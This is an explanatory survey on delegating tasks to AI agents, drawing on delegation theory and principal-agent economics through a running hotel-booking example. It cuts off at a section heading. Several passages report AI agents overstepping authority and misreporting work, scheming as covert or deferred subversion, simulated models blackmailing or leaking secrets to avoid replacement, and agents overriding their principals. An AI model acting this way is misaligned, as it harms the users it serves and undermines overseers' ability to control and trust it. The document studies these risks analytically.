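# Delegating tasks to AI agents: trust, private information and competition

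## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

Delegation means giving someone else a task to carry out on one's behalf. People delegate to employees, lawyers and travel agents, and now also to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching websites, writing code, sending messages and making payments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, have analysed delegation between programs since at least the 1990s. Economists have spent longer studying the conflicts that delegation creates.

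The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. A principal who is an individual and gives the agent its instructions is also called the user. An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. It may also deal or compete with counterpart agents, which act for different principals.

Suppose a user tells her agent to book a conference hotel for under $200 a night. The agent has data from her past trips showing that she would pay $260 if pressed. It has to deal with the hotels' agents, which quote prices and sell rooms, while other attendees' agents try to book the same last rooms. It may also delegate some of the searching to a sub-agent. The user is the principal, and the counterparts are the hotels' agents, as sellers, and the other attendees' agents, as rivals.

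### Delegation, advice and automation

A user who asks a chatbot which hotels are near the venue gets information and then books a room herself. Mittal and colleagues distinguish this kind of advice from delegation, in which the user transfers the authority to execute the task and the agent acts in her place. They also distinguish delegation to AI agents from older automation, which runs predefined workflows within a fixed set of actions. The instruction "Book me a hotel" leaves out almost everything about how to do it, so the agent has to decide the rest. Delegating to an AI agent therefore always gives it some discretion, meaning a set of actions it may choose from without asking.

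*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) normally reserves the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a system subroutine would handle. When the booking agent calls a function that converts euros into dollars, it isn't delegating, because the function has nothing to interpret.

Discretion alone does not make a system somebody's agent, though. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also classifies systems by whether they have an operative mandate. An agent with a mandate is a delegated agent, and an agent without one is autonomous. A system that has a mandate but lacks agency is only a delegated system.

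### Weak, mild and strict delegation

Computer scientists commonly described an agent as something that performs tasks "on behalf of" someone. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued that this description needed a theory of delegation, and they set out an influential account of how one agent relies on another in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They restated the core of that account a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. Agent A delegates when it needs or likes an action of agent B and includes that action in its own plan, whether or not B knows.

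In weak delegation, A exploits what B will do anyway. A wants the result, believes that B can achieve it and will do so in time, and prefers to get it through B. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these beliefs and preferences A's trust in B. A then decides to rely on B instead of doing the task itself. For example, if a hotel releases its unsold conference rooms at six every evening, the booking agent can wait until then without contacting anyone.

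In mild delegation, the delegator also influences the other agent, but the two have no agreement. The booking agent might show a hotel's agent a competitor's lower rate, expecting the hotel's agent to lower its rate too. In *Delegation and mental states*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) formalize the boundary between exploiting and inducing in a logic of belief, preference and action. They define every delegator as wanting the other agent to bring about a result and not believing that the result already holds. A passive delegator also thinks it possible that the other will act whatever the delegator now does. An active delegator believes that the other will not act without its intervention, and does not believe that the result will come about without the other. They prove that an active delegator intends the other to act and that a passive delegator does not. The slides of a talk with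 the same title illustrate the difference with Gabriela, who either expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom or forces her flatmate to do it.

Strict delegation requires explicit agreement. B knows that A is relying on it, accepts the task and commits itself to A, and A and B mutually believe all of this. In the hotel example, only the relations between user and agent and between agent and sub-agent meet these conditions. If the hotel's agent cuts its price under pressure, it helps the user's plan but is still acting for the hotel.

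The definition of strict delegation depends heavily on mental states, and whether a language model has beliefs or commitments is an open question. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow basic delegation to a "non cognitive" agent, which A need not assume has any intention. For strict delegation to an AI system, acceptance probably has to be understood functionally, to mean that the system registers the instruction as its task and keeps working on it. Any commitment that a court would recognise has to come from a person or a company.

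### Closed and open delegation

Delegation also varies in how much the principal specifies, regardless of how the two sides come to rely on each other. In closed delegation, A prescribes the steps and B only executes them, as when A tells B to book a standard room at a particular hotel, through the conference site, at the listed rate of $189. In open delegation, A gives only a result or an abstract action, and B has to work out the plan. Most real instructions fall between the two, including the one in the earlier hotel example, which sets a goal and a price limit and leaves the rest to B.

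A principal may leave a task open by preference or because they lack know-how or skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress another reason, that the principal doesn't know what conditions will be when the agent acts. For example, a user cannot name the right hotel on Monday if it may be full on Tuesday. They also identify another kind of openness in orders such as "do it if it is the case", where the agent decides whether to act at all. The principal can check the result, hand the check to the agent or a third party, or skip it. An agent that checks its own work has more autonomy than one whose work the principal checks.

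The better an agent is at solving problems on its own, the more likely it is to return something its principal did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways in which an agent can depart from the literal request to be helpful. It can do more than the principal asked (overhelp), reach the requested result by a different plan (critical help), or drop the request in favour of an interest the principal had not considered (hyper-critical help). For example, an agent gives critical help when a user tells it to book a room through the conference site and it finds her a cheaper one outside that site.

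Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, tested this with 84 museum visitors in Rome. Each visitor named a favourite artistic period, and a small humanoid robot then offered two virtual tours. The first kept to that period, while the second drew on the visitor's wider profile, such as tolerance of crowds, and could include important works from other periods. On a five-point scale, visitors rated the second tour higher (3.52 against 3.17) but were less satisfied with the robot's choice (3.48 against 3.82). The satisfaction scores call for some caution, because visitors were asked to compare the choice with their stated tastes, and a tour that departs from those tastes will tend to score lower. Still, people can like a result and object to how the agent reached it.

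### Borderline cases

A script that checks one hotel's rate every night and books as soon as the rate drops below $200 can spend the user's money while she sleeps. It is still automation under a mandate, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls a delegated system, because she has fixed both the trigger and the action. If the trigger were "when the price looks good", the program would have to judge what counts as good, and this would be open delegation even though the booking step is the same.

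An assistant that draws up a shortlist of three hotels and waits for the user to click on one is harder to classify. The user commits the money, which suggests that the assistant is giving advice. But the assistant has ruled out every other hotel in town, and Falcone and Castelfranchi count searching and choosing among the things a principal can delegate. The user is best described as delegating the search and keeping the purchase, though she has little control over the purchase if she always clicks on the first hotel.

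Suppose a user cancels her trip at noon and her agent is still bidding for hotel rooms at one. The agent is behaving as it did before, but it no longer acts for her because the cancellation ended its mandate.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is permission to act in the principal's name, within limits. Responsibility is a duty to see that something happens. Accountability means having to explain afterwards what happened and bear the consequences. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi distinguishes bare delegation, in which X merely counts on Y to act, from institutional delegation, in which X also empowers Y and passes on resources and some responsibility or duty.

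The hotel agent has authority to spend up to $200 a night. It also has information that the user would go to $260, but her willingness to pay more does not give it permission to spend more, so a booking at $240 would exceed its authority even if she turned out to be pleased. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) shows how software could enforce such limits. It treats delegation as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, which an access-control system evaluates continuously while the agent runs. The grant of authority can be unconditional, or it can depend on circumstances, expire at a set time or require approval from several people. It can also carry a depth limit, such as one that lets the hotel agent delegate to a sub-agent but stops the sub-agent from delegating further.

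Responsibility behaves differently, because a principal can pass it on and still have it. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, separate responsibility for a state of affairs (the user has a room on the night) from responsibility for an action (someone submits the booking). In slightly simplified notation, write S(x, A) for "x is responsible for achieving A". If x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, two things follow in their logic:

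- S(x, S(y, A)) → S(y, A): the delegate is responsible.
- S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A): so is the delegator.

The second rule is an axiom, taken from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. It conflicts with Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory of action, in which S(x, S(y, A)) is false whenever x and y are different agents, because each agent chooses independently and x cannot guarantee what y will do. The dispute is about whether responsibility requires control. Under Norman and Reed's axiom, a user is responsible for her agent's conduct even if she cannot predict it and so has little control over it.

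An AI agent can produce a record of what it did, but people and organisations bear the consequences, such as paying a cancellation fee. Tomašev and colleagues warn that unless AI delegation ties authority to responsibility, as human delegation traditionally does, it will be hard to say who is at fault when something goes wrong, and longer chains of agents make this harder.

Users appear to care whether an AI agent stays within its authority, separately from whether it gets good results. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review article, introduces the term "delegation fidelity" for users' sense that an AI system kept to the goals, constraints and permissions they had authorised. Mittal and colleagues looked for such breaches in 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, excluding cases where the agent was merely incapable of the task.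 They found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure of conduct, and sorted the failures into 23 categories, including overstepping authority and misreporting what the agent had done. The count is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because people choose what to post and these forums are mostly about coding. In a follow-up study, the failures that 73 experienced users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

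### Intelligent AI Delegation

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, have made the most explicit recent attempt to turn these ideas into a design for AI agents. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, clarifies intent, and includes ways for the parties to establish trust. The delegator and the delegate can each be a human or an AI system. They distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. This is close to the older contrast between closed and open delegation.

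They list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Four matter most when an agent deals with outsiders on that person's behalf.

Verifiability is how easily one can check the outcome. A booking confirmation shows the price and dates, but not whether a better room was available. Reversibility is how far one can undo the effects, so a non-refundable booking calls for tighter control than a refundable one. Contextuality is how much background information the task needs and how sensitive that information is. An agent that reads the user's calendar and old invoices will choose better, but it could also leak more. Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference. An agent needs the user's feedback to judge whether a hotel is "somewhere nice", but not to check that it costs under $200.

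The framework has five requirements:

- Dynamic assessment: the delegator keeps estimating a delegate's present competence, load and resources, and does not rely on a reputation score alone.
- Adaptive execution: it can switch delegates in the middle of a task if performance drops or circumstances change.
- Structural transparency: an audit trail makes it possible to tell incompetence from malice.
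- Scalable market coordination: delegators advertise tasks and agents bid for them, with trust and reputation mechanisms in support.
- Systemic resilience: strict roles, bounded permissions and a variety of delegates keep one failure from spreading.

For safety, the paper also proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a piece of work only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise splits it until each piece can be checked. This suits software, which has automated tests, better than it suits the hotel task. Someone can check the price, dates and distance from the venue, but not whether the agent bargained hard or whether the user would have preferred another hotel. Verification and contracts also add overhead, which the paper acknowledges may exceed the value of short, low-stakes, predictable tasks. Booking a single hotel night may well be such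 a task.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether agents built this way would fail less often than agents using the simpler heuristics the authors criticise.

### Four problems in one hotel booking

The hotel agent starts out knowing only some of what the user wants. She gave a price limit but didn't mention noise, breakfast or the walk to the venue. The agent has to guess or ask whether she would prefer a $205 room next door to the venue over a $195 room an hour away. If she has to answer ten such questions, delegating the booking saves her little or no effort.

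The agent also holds a private user model, which is what it knows or infers about her preferences, limits and circumstances. The $260 figure is her reservation price, the most she would pay. Knowing it helps her agent judge when it is worth calling her. If a hotel's agent learned it, the hotel's agent would have little reason to quote her a lower price.

The booking agent also has to decide how much to trust other agents. Suppose a hotel's agent claims that two rooms are left, and a sub-agent reports that it has compared every hotel within a mile. The booking agent cannot fully check either claim, and the hotel's agent has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

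Competition makes each of these decisions more urgent. If the agent waits, the price might fall, or another attendee's agent might take the room. The four problems also make one another worse. A false claim of scarcity is an easy way to push the booking agent into revealing that its user would pay more than $200, and real competition makes the claim believable. The user sees only a confirmation email. She faces hidden action, because she cannot observe how hard the agent bargained, and hidden information, because she does not know which offers it turned down.

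## The economic theory of agency and how far it fits AI agents

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies the problems that arise when one party acts for another, and how contracts can address them. Economists developed it to explain relationships among people and firms, such as those between shareholders and managers, insurers and drivers, or employers and staff. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service on its behalf and delegates some decision-making authority to it. They argue that if both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests.

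They divide agency costs into three parts. The principal spends on monitoring, which for them includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The agent may spend on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal or will compensate her if it does. The "residual loss" is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for her. Suppose a user spends $10 worth of her time checking the hotel agent's work, the company that sells the agent spends $5 on a refund guarantee, and she still gets a room worth $20 less to her than the best one available. The agency costs total $35, of which $20 is residual loss.

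Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal got and the result a fully informed, loyal agent could have given her. It is closest to Jensen and Meckling's residual loss. Eliminating it is usually not worthwhile, because another hour of checking might recover only $5 of a $20 loss, less than the hour is worth.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe after delegating, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyses it as follows. An agent chooses an effort a, and effort and luck together produce an outcome x. The principal sees x but not a, so she can only promise a payment s(x) that depends on the outcome. The agent gets U(s(x)) − V(a), which is the value he places on the money minus what the effort costs him. The principal looks for the best payment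 rule under two constraints:

- Participation: the agent must expect at least as much as he could get elsewhere.
- Incentive: the effort she wants must be the effort he would choose for himself, given s(x).

If the principal could observe the agent's effort, the incentive constraint would disappear. She could demand the right effort, penalise anything less, and otherwise share the risk in whatever way suited them both.

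Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort, a, equals the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. He values a payment w at 2√w, so each extra dollar is worth less to him than the last, and his effort lowers his welfare by a². With particular weights on the two sides' interests, an owner who could see his effort would pay him a flat 1/4 to work at a = 1. An owner who sees only the running time x does best by paying (1/4 + x/2)², and the repairman then chooses a = 1/2. The weighted total of their welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16, partly because he works less and partly because he dislikes pay that varies with luck.

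Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. When it concerns the agent's own type, and the principal has to choose an agent before learning it, the problem is adverse selection. The standard example, from George Akerlof's work in 1970, is the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and average quality drops. A user choosing among ten booking agents that all advertise "the best rates" is in the same position. An agent can also learn something after the principal has hired it, for example that every cheap hotel near the venue is full. Holmström extends his model to this case and finds that much the same results hold.

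### What each remedy needs

Monitoring needs a signal that carries information about the agent's conduct beyond what the outcome reveals. Holmström formalizes this by letting f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing outcome x and extra signal y together when effort is a. If f splits into g(x, y) · h(x; a), then y adds nothing about effort beyond what x shows and has no value in a contract. Otherwise, both sides can gain from a contract that uses y, however noisy it is, provided that the signal is free. For the repairman, y might show whether the part that failed was one he looks after, and the best contract pays him more when it was not. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this as the result economists believe is most robust in the study of moral hazard.

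Signals are rarely free, and Holmström discusses two ways to spend less on them. The principal can check at random, or only when the outcome is bad. If a check reveals the agent's conduct exactly and the principal can impose heavy enough penalties, a very small chance of a check is enough to keep the agent honest.

Screening, the usual remedy for adverse selection, requires an offer that good and bad agents value differently. Suppose that good booking agents find a suitable room 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. A contract that pays $10 for a success and charges $15 for a failure is worth $7.50 on average to a good agent and −$2.50 to a bad one, so bad agents stay away. The contract works only if both sides can verify the outcome and the agent can lose money. A program with no money of its own can't pay the $15 charge, but the company that sells it can.

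Paying for results also requires a measurable outcome and an agent that cares about the pay. It works best when the agent does not mind risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because such an agent can bear all the project's risk and then has a full incentive to work at the efficient level.

The trouble with paying for results is that most jobs have several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. In Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the agent divides effort t = (t₁, …, tₙ) among tasks at a total cost C(t). The principal sees noisy measures x and pays a wage αᵀx + β, where α sets the bonus on each measure and β is the fixed part. With μ(t) for the expected measures, Σ for the covariance of the noise and r for the agent's aversion to risk, the contract is worth this much to the agent:

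αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The last term is what risky pay costs the agent. Holmström and Milgrom focus on the case in which C depends only on total effort. An hour on one task is then as burdensome to the agent as an hour on another, so the agent shifts its hours to the task with the higher bonus. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would take time away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

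The same thing would happen with a hotel-booking agent that earned a bonus for every dollar it saved below $200, because the bonus would favour cheap rooms beside the motorway over quiet ones. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one part of the job can be measured well. Their result depends on the agent doing some work on every part without a bonus. This is a strong assumption about people, but it describes a language model trained to be helpful fairly well.

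Holmström and Milgrom also find that a principal with two agents should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with strong incentives only for the first agent. The principal can also restrict an agent's activities instead of rewarding the ones she wants. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says his thinking moved from narrow models of pay towards a view of firms as combining pay with many non-financial instruments.

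### The argument that multi-agent systems are principal-agent problems

Computer scientists who build multi-agent systems have traditionally assumed that all the agents in one system want the same thing. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that this assumption no longer holds for agents built on language models. They have in mind a supervisor agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their outputs, and they apply the same reasoning to a human who delegates to a model. Their argument runs as follows:

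1. Agents receive inputs specific to their tasks, which the principal does not automatically see.
2. To be fully informed, the principal would have to obtain and process every tool call, document and reasoning trace, which is costly.
3. There is therefore relevant information about what the agents knew and did that the principal lacks.
4. Agents can develop aims that diverge from the principal's.
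5. Private information and diverging aims together make a principal-agent problem, so the principal should turn to mechanism design.

Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules in advance so that agents who follow their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Rauba and colleagues describe a mechanism as a decision rule, which restricts or selects outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments. If agent i has private type θᵢ, its payoff is uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ, where x is the outcome and mᵢ is the payment.

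Rauba and colleagues apply this distinction to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its principal does not share. An agent that already acts against its principal and hides it ("covert subversion") is a case of hidden action. An agent that behaves well for now so that people will trust and deploy it ("deferred subversion") is a case of adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues conclude that AI researchers do not need the newer terms. They concede that the distinction is less clear than in economics, because it is hard to say what counts as a contract with a language model, and suggest treating public release as the point when the contract is made.

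Rauba and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a goldmine. A worker either works hard, at a personal cost of 10, or shirks at no cost. The mine yields $2,000 in a good outcome and $500 in a bad one, and the chance of a good outcome is 2/3 with hard work and 1/3 without. Under a fixed wage the worker shirks, so the employer pays nothing and expects $1,000. They state that a bonus of $100 for a good outcome is the smallest that makes hard work worthwhile, and that it leaves the employer with about $1,433.

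With an effort cost of 10, the necessary bonus is lower. The worker prefers hard work if (2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w, which gives w ≥ 30. The employer then expects 1,500 − 20 = $1,480, which strengthens the point that a bonus pays for itself. If she could observe effort, she would pay $10 for it and keep $1,490, so the agency loss from hidden action is $10. This loss arises only because wages cannot go below zero. If she could pay $20 after a good outcome and charge $10 after a bad one, the worker would still work hard, his expected pay would just cover his effort, and she would expect to keep $1,490.

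### How hidden an AI agent's actions are

The operator of an AI agent can record its every search, message and payment, whereas an employer cannot replay an employee's working day. The agent's actions therefore need not be hidden in the strict sense of Holmström's model. But someone still has to read the record, as Rauba and colleagues point out. If reading the log of a hotel search takes an hour and booking the room by hand takes forty minutes, a user who reads every log would save time by booking the room herself.

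Holmström's partial checks fit this situation well. Reading one log in ten takes an average of six minutes per booking, and reading only the logs of bookings above $190 might take less. The penalty is harder to apply to AI agents. A random check deters a human agent because he will suffer if the principal catches him, and a language model has nothing comparable to lose. Checks on software are useful in another way, because a developer who finds a fault in one log can correct it in every copy of the agent.

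The company that runs the agent may also withhold the logs and hand over only the result. Even when a user can read the agent's stated reasoning, she cannot rely on it, because experiments cited by Rauba and colleagues found that such explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Often she does not need the reasoning. To find out whether the hotel agent turned down a better room, for example, she needs only the list of offers it received.

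A second AI system could do the reading. Rauba and colleagues accept that machine time is cheap but point out that models can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tend to lose information in long inputs. They add that a principal who observed everything would have little reason to delegate. This last claim is too strong, because checking work is often much quicker than doing it, as with software that has automated tests. The second and third steps of their argument therefore hold much better for some tasks than for others, and are weakest where a quick test settles whether the work is good.

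### Whether an AI agent has interests that a contract can reach

The goldmine worker digs harder because he wants the $30. A language model draws no wage and has no other job to go to, so the participation constraint doesn't apply to it, and the incentive constraint applies only if something in the contract matters to the model. Telling the agent that it will earn a bonus for a quiet room may change what it does, but only because of how the model responds to text. Agency theory doesn't predict the size or even the direction of that effect.

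Rauba and colleagues answer a related objection, that real agents are not the rational maximisers of economic models. They reply that the assumption suits language-model agents better than people, because developers train these agents to optimise objective functions. But selecting a system in training for scoring well on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective in use, let alone a new payment that a principal offers. The fourth step of the argument, that aims can diverge, has better support. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was their only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The scenarios left the models few alternatives, so the simulations show that such conflicts can occur but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary booking agent would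 face one.

Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran a more everyday test, which they described in a comment on a blog post about agency theory and AI. They gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the principal's objectives conflicted with the models' own dispositions, and agents of both kinds overrode the principal. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the experimenters changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the dispositions it had learned in training. Both models are now old, but the test still shows a conflict that came from training, with no payment that the user could have raised or lowered.

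The company that runs a model resembles the agent of economic theory much more closely than the model does. It earns revenue, pays for computing, and has other uses for its machines and staff. It may also know things that its customers do not, such as which model handled a request or whether a hotel chain pays it a commission. Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a nexus of contracts among individuals and warn against treating it as a person with intentions of its own. A commercial AI agent also operates under contracts among the user, the company that sells the service and the developer of the underlying model, and economic incentives apply directly to those parties.

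A decision rule, such as a spending limit that the payment system enforces, works on an AI agent whatever its objectives, but a transfer rule works only on someone who wants the money, which usually means the company.

### Training as an incomplete contract

Unlike an employer, a developer can shape what the agent pursues before it starts work. One way to fit this into agency theory is to treat training as the contract. It would be an unusually strong contract, since an agent that really had the principal's aims would need no bonus or supervision. The agency problem also vanishes in Holmström and Milgrom's model when the two sides share an objective.

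Training is also a contract with many gaps. Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every circumstance, either because nobody foresaw the circumstance or because no court could verify it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on such contracts offers a framework for getting AI systems to do what people intend. The hotel user's instructions have similar gaps, and she would not bother to write a list of conditions long enough to close them all. Between people, custom and common sense fill most such gaps, and courts deal with some of the rest. An AI agent fills them according to what it learned in training, which may not resemble what the user would have said.

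Training also involves different parties from an employment contract. The contract binds the employer and the employee who agreed to it, whereas the developer decides what to reward in training before the user arrives. If the developer rewards answers that please people quickly, a user who wants slow, careful bargaining gets an agent with dispositions that don't quite suit her, and no wording of her contract with the company will fully change them.

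### Principals who understand less than their agents

Economists and AI researchers have also disagreed about what agency theory implies for far more capable agents. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had argued that people might gradually lose control of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals and seek influence. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), by the economist Robin Hanson, replied that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency problems. Much of Hanson's case concerns agency rents, what an agent earns beyond the amount needed to make it do the job. The goldmine worker with a $30 bonus earns a rent of $10, since he expects $20 in pay for effort that costs him $10.

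Hanson lists the factors that economists have found to make agency harder, including hidden actions and information, noisy outcomes, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence is not on the list, and economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as they can be, yet still predict modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

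The same models' assumptions about the principal weaken this defence. In most of them she is as rational as the agent and knows every action open to it, even though she cannot see which one it takes. The worry is that the agent will find an option that never occurred to her. Suppose the hotel agent reserves refundable rooms at ten hotels and cancels nine at the last minute, and several of the hotels then refuse the user's future bookings. If she never thought of this, she will not have forbidden it in her instructions or set up checks for it.

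Economists could add such blind spots to their models, and human principals certainly have them. But the modeller would have to choose which harmful action the principal overlooks, and the harm would follow almost directly from that choice. Such a model cannot show how likely the oversight is. Standard models also assume that someone enforces the contract. That is reasonable for a hotel booking, where there are card issuers and courts, but much less so for a system capable enough to evade them. Rents are also a poor measure of Christiano's fear, which concerns what AI systems might do with influence once they have it. The existing literature therefore gives no strong reason to expect disaster, but not much reassurance against it.

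Some of Hanson's factors are still useful because they can be applied to AI agents one by one. Copies of a model are easy to replace, which should keep rents low. But they may also coordinate easily, which Hanson counts among the factors that make agency harder. Which effect is larger will depend on the market.

Researchers on the foundations of agency use the term robust delegation for the problem of handing work to an agent more intelligent than oneself, with good reason to expect it to keep serving one's goals. The principal has the advantage of choosing or designing the agent. After that, the agent has most of the advantages, because the principal may be unable to judge its plans or even to state her goals in terms that fit what it knows. Pay and monitoring help little, since both depend on her recognising good work.

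### A firm that sells its agent's output

Agency theory fits best where a firm runs an AI agent for paying customers and the customers can grade the result. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out this case in full in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. Firms commonly charge by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. This gives a firm a reason to make its agent wordy, and the firm can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. In Sreenivas and Larson's alternative, the customer, as the principal, pays for quality.

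The firm chooses a model and a number of tokens x, and the principal sees neither. She sees only the quality q of the output, measured as the percentage of correct answers, and pays the firm a share α of its value. More tokens improve quality, but by less and less:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, counted in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the principal, the firm earns αq − cx. One more token raises its pay by αMke^(−kx), so it stops when that amount has fallen to c:

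x* = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk)

τ is the activation threshold. If the firm's share is below τ, it spends no tokens, because even the first one costs more than it earns. Substituting x* gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α) and a payoff to the firm of M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)].

The principal keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). Giving the agent a larger share α improves the work but leaves her less of its value. She keeps the most, M(1 − √τ)², when α = √τ.

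That answer assumes the firm has only one model. Suppose it has a cheap one with a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, and a strong one with a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09. For the strong model alone, the best share is √0.09 = 0.30, which would give the principal 44.1. But at 0.30 the firm earns 10.8 with the cheap model and 9.1 with the strong one, so it uses the cheap one and the principal gets 36.4. The firm earns the same from either model at a share of about 0.416, and uses the strong one at higher shares.

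| Share paid to the firm | Model used | Quality | Principal's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | cheap | 48.0 | 38.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | cheap | 52.0 | 36.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.30, if she could dictate the model | strong | 63.0 | 44.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.416 | strong | 70.5 | 41.2 | 16.9 |

Her best offer is therefore 0.416. Using the cheap model at its best share of 0.20 would give her 38.4. The token budget changes abruptly when the firm switches models. If k is 0.005 for both models, the firm uses about 468 tokens per question on the cheap model just below the threshold and about 306 on the strong model just above it.

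The example also shows the size of the agency loss. If one party owned the model and kept all the proceeds, it would use the strong model and earn 62.4 after token costs. Under the best contract, the principal gets 41.2, or 21.2 less. Most of the difference, 16.9, goes to the firm as profit. The remaining 4.3 or so is lost to both of them, because the firm still uses fewer tokens than would be efficient.

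Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed fee could remove the loss. The firm would pay the principal 62.4 in advance for the right to do the job and keep the full value of its output (α = 1). They note that this is not always realistic. It is hard to imagine, for example, a user selling a booking company the right to find her a room. If the firm cannot pay the principal, the best fixed fee is zero and the problem is the same as the one above. A constant cost of checking quality does not change the best share, but the principal should offer no contract if a check costs more than the 41.2 she would gain.

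Two models do not always create this conflict. If the strong model has the lower activation threshold, the firm uses it at every share that induces any work, despite its higher price per token. At the other extreme, the strong model is so expensive that the firm would not use it at any share up to 1. Models that reason at length also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers. When two models are alike in this respect, the extra cost raises the share at which the firm switches.

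Sreenivas and Larson tested whether real models follow the curve by running six small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families on 2,962 mathematics problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The curve fit every model very closely, with R² of at least 0.98. On the mathematics problems, the smaller Llama model levelled off at 50% and the larger at 82%. Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels where a switch would occur, so the study shows that the conflict is possible with real models but not how common it is at market prices.

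Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether a firm could find its best response without knowing the formulas. Over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, a learning algorithm received random shares and chose a model and one of 21 token budgets each time. For the two Llama models on mathematics, theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.409. For the DeepSeek pair, the figures were 0.731 and 0.817. Where theory predicted that one model would always win, the algorithm learned to use only that model. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds against an already trained firm and settled close to the best one. Both results are encouraging, but the first partly reflects the design, because the firm's algorithm was given inputs that match the form of the theoretical payoff.

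The theory fit less well when a language model made the firm's decisions. Sreenivas and Larson gave three larger models the prices, the goal of maximising profit and a record of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the strong model more often as the share rose. Two of them also chose it too often at low shares, and all three used fewer tokens than was optimal. An AI agent told to maximise profit therefore behaves only roughly like the agent in the theory, even when the payoff is explicit and the task is arithmetic.

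All of this assumes that the principal can score quality, which is simple for mathematics problems with known answers. Sreenivas and Larson leave tasks without such answers to future work. A user who pays a booking company ten cents for every dollar a room's price is below $200 has a linear contract much like theirs, but it rewards only a low price, which is just one of the things she wants. The company earns most by finding the cheapest room she will accept.

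## How much discretion to give the agent

If a user cannot write a contract that rewards everything she wants, she can still limit what her agent may do. For example, she can forbid it to spend more than $200 a night on a hotel or to book one more than a mile from the venue. But the agent usually has more information than she does when it acts, so a limit strict enough to keep it from serving other interests will sometimes also rule out the best option for her.

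Holmström posed this trade-off as the delegation problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis. An agent observes a fact that the principal cannot see, and the right action depends on it. The two disagree somewhat about which action is right. The principal cannot pay or fine the agent, so she can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent then takes the permitted action it likes best. The agent's discretion ranges from none, if she permits a single action, to full, if she permits every action.

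### The best cap in the standard case

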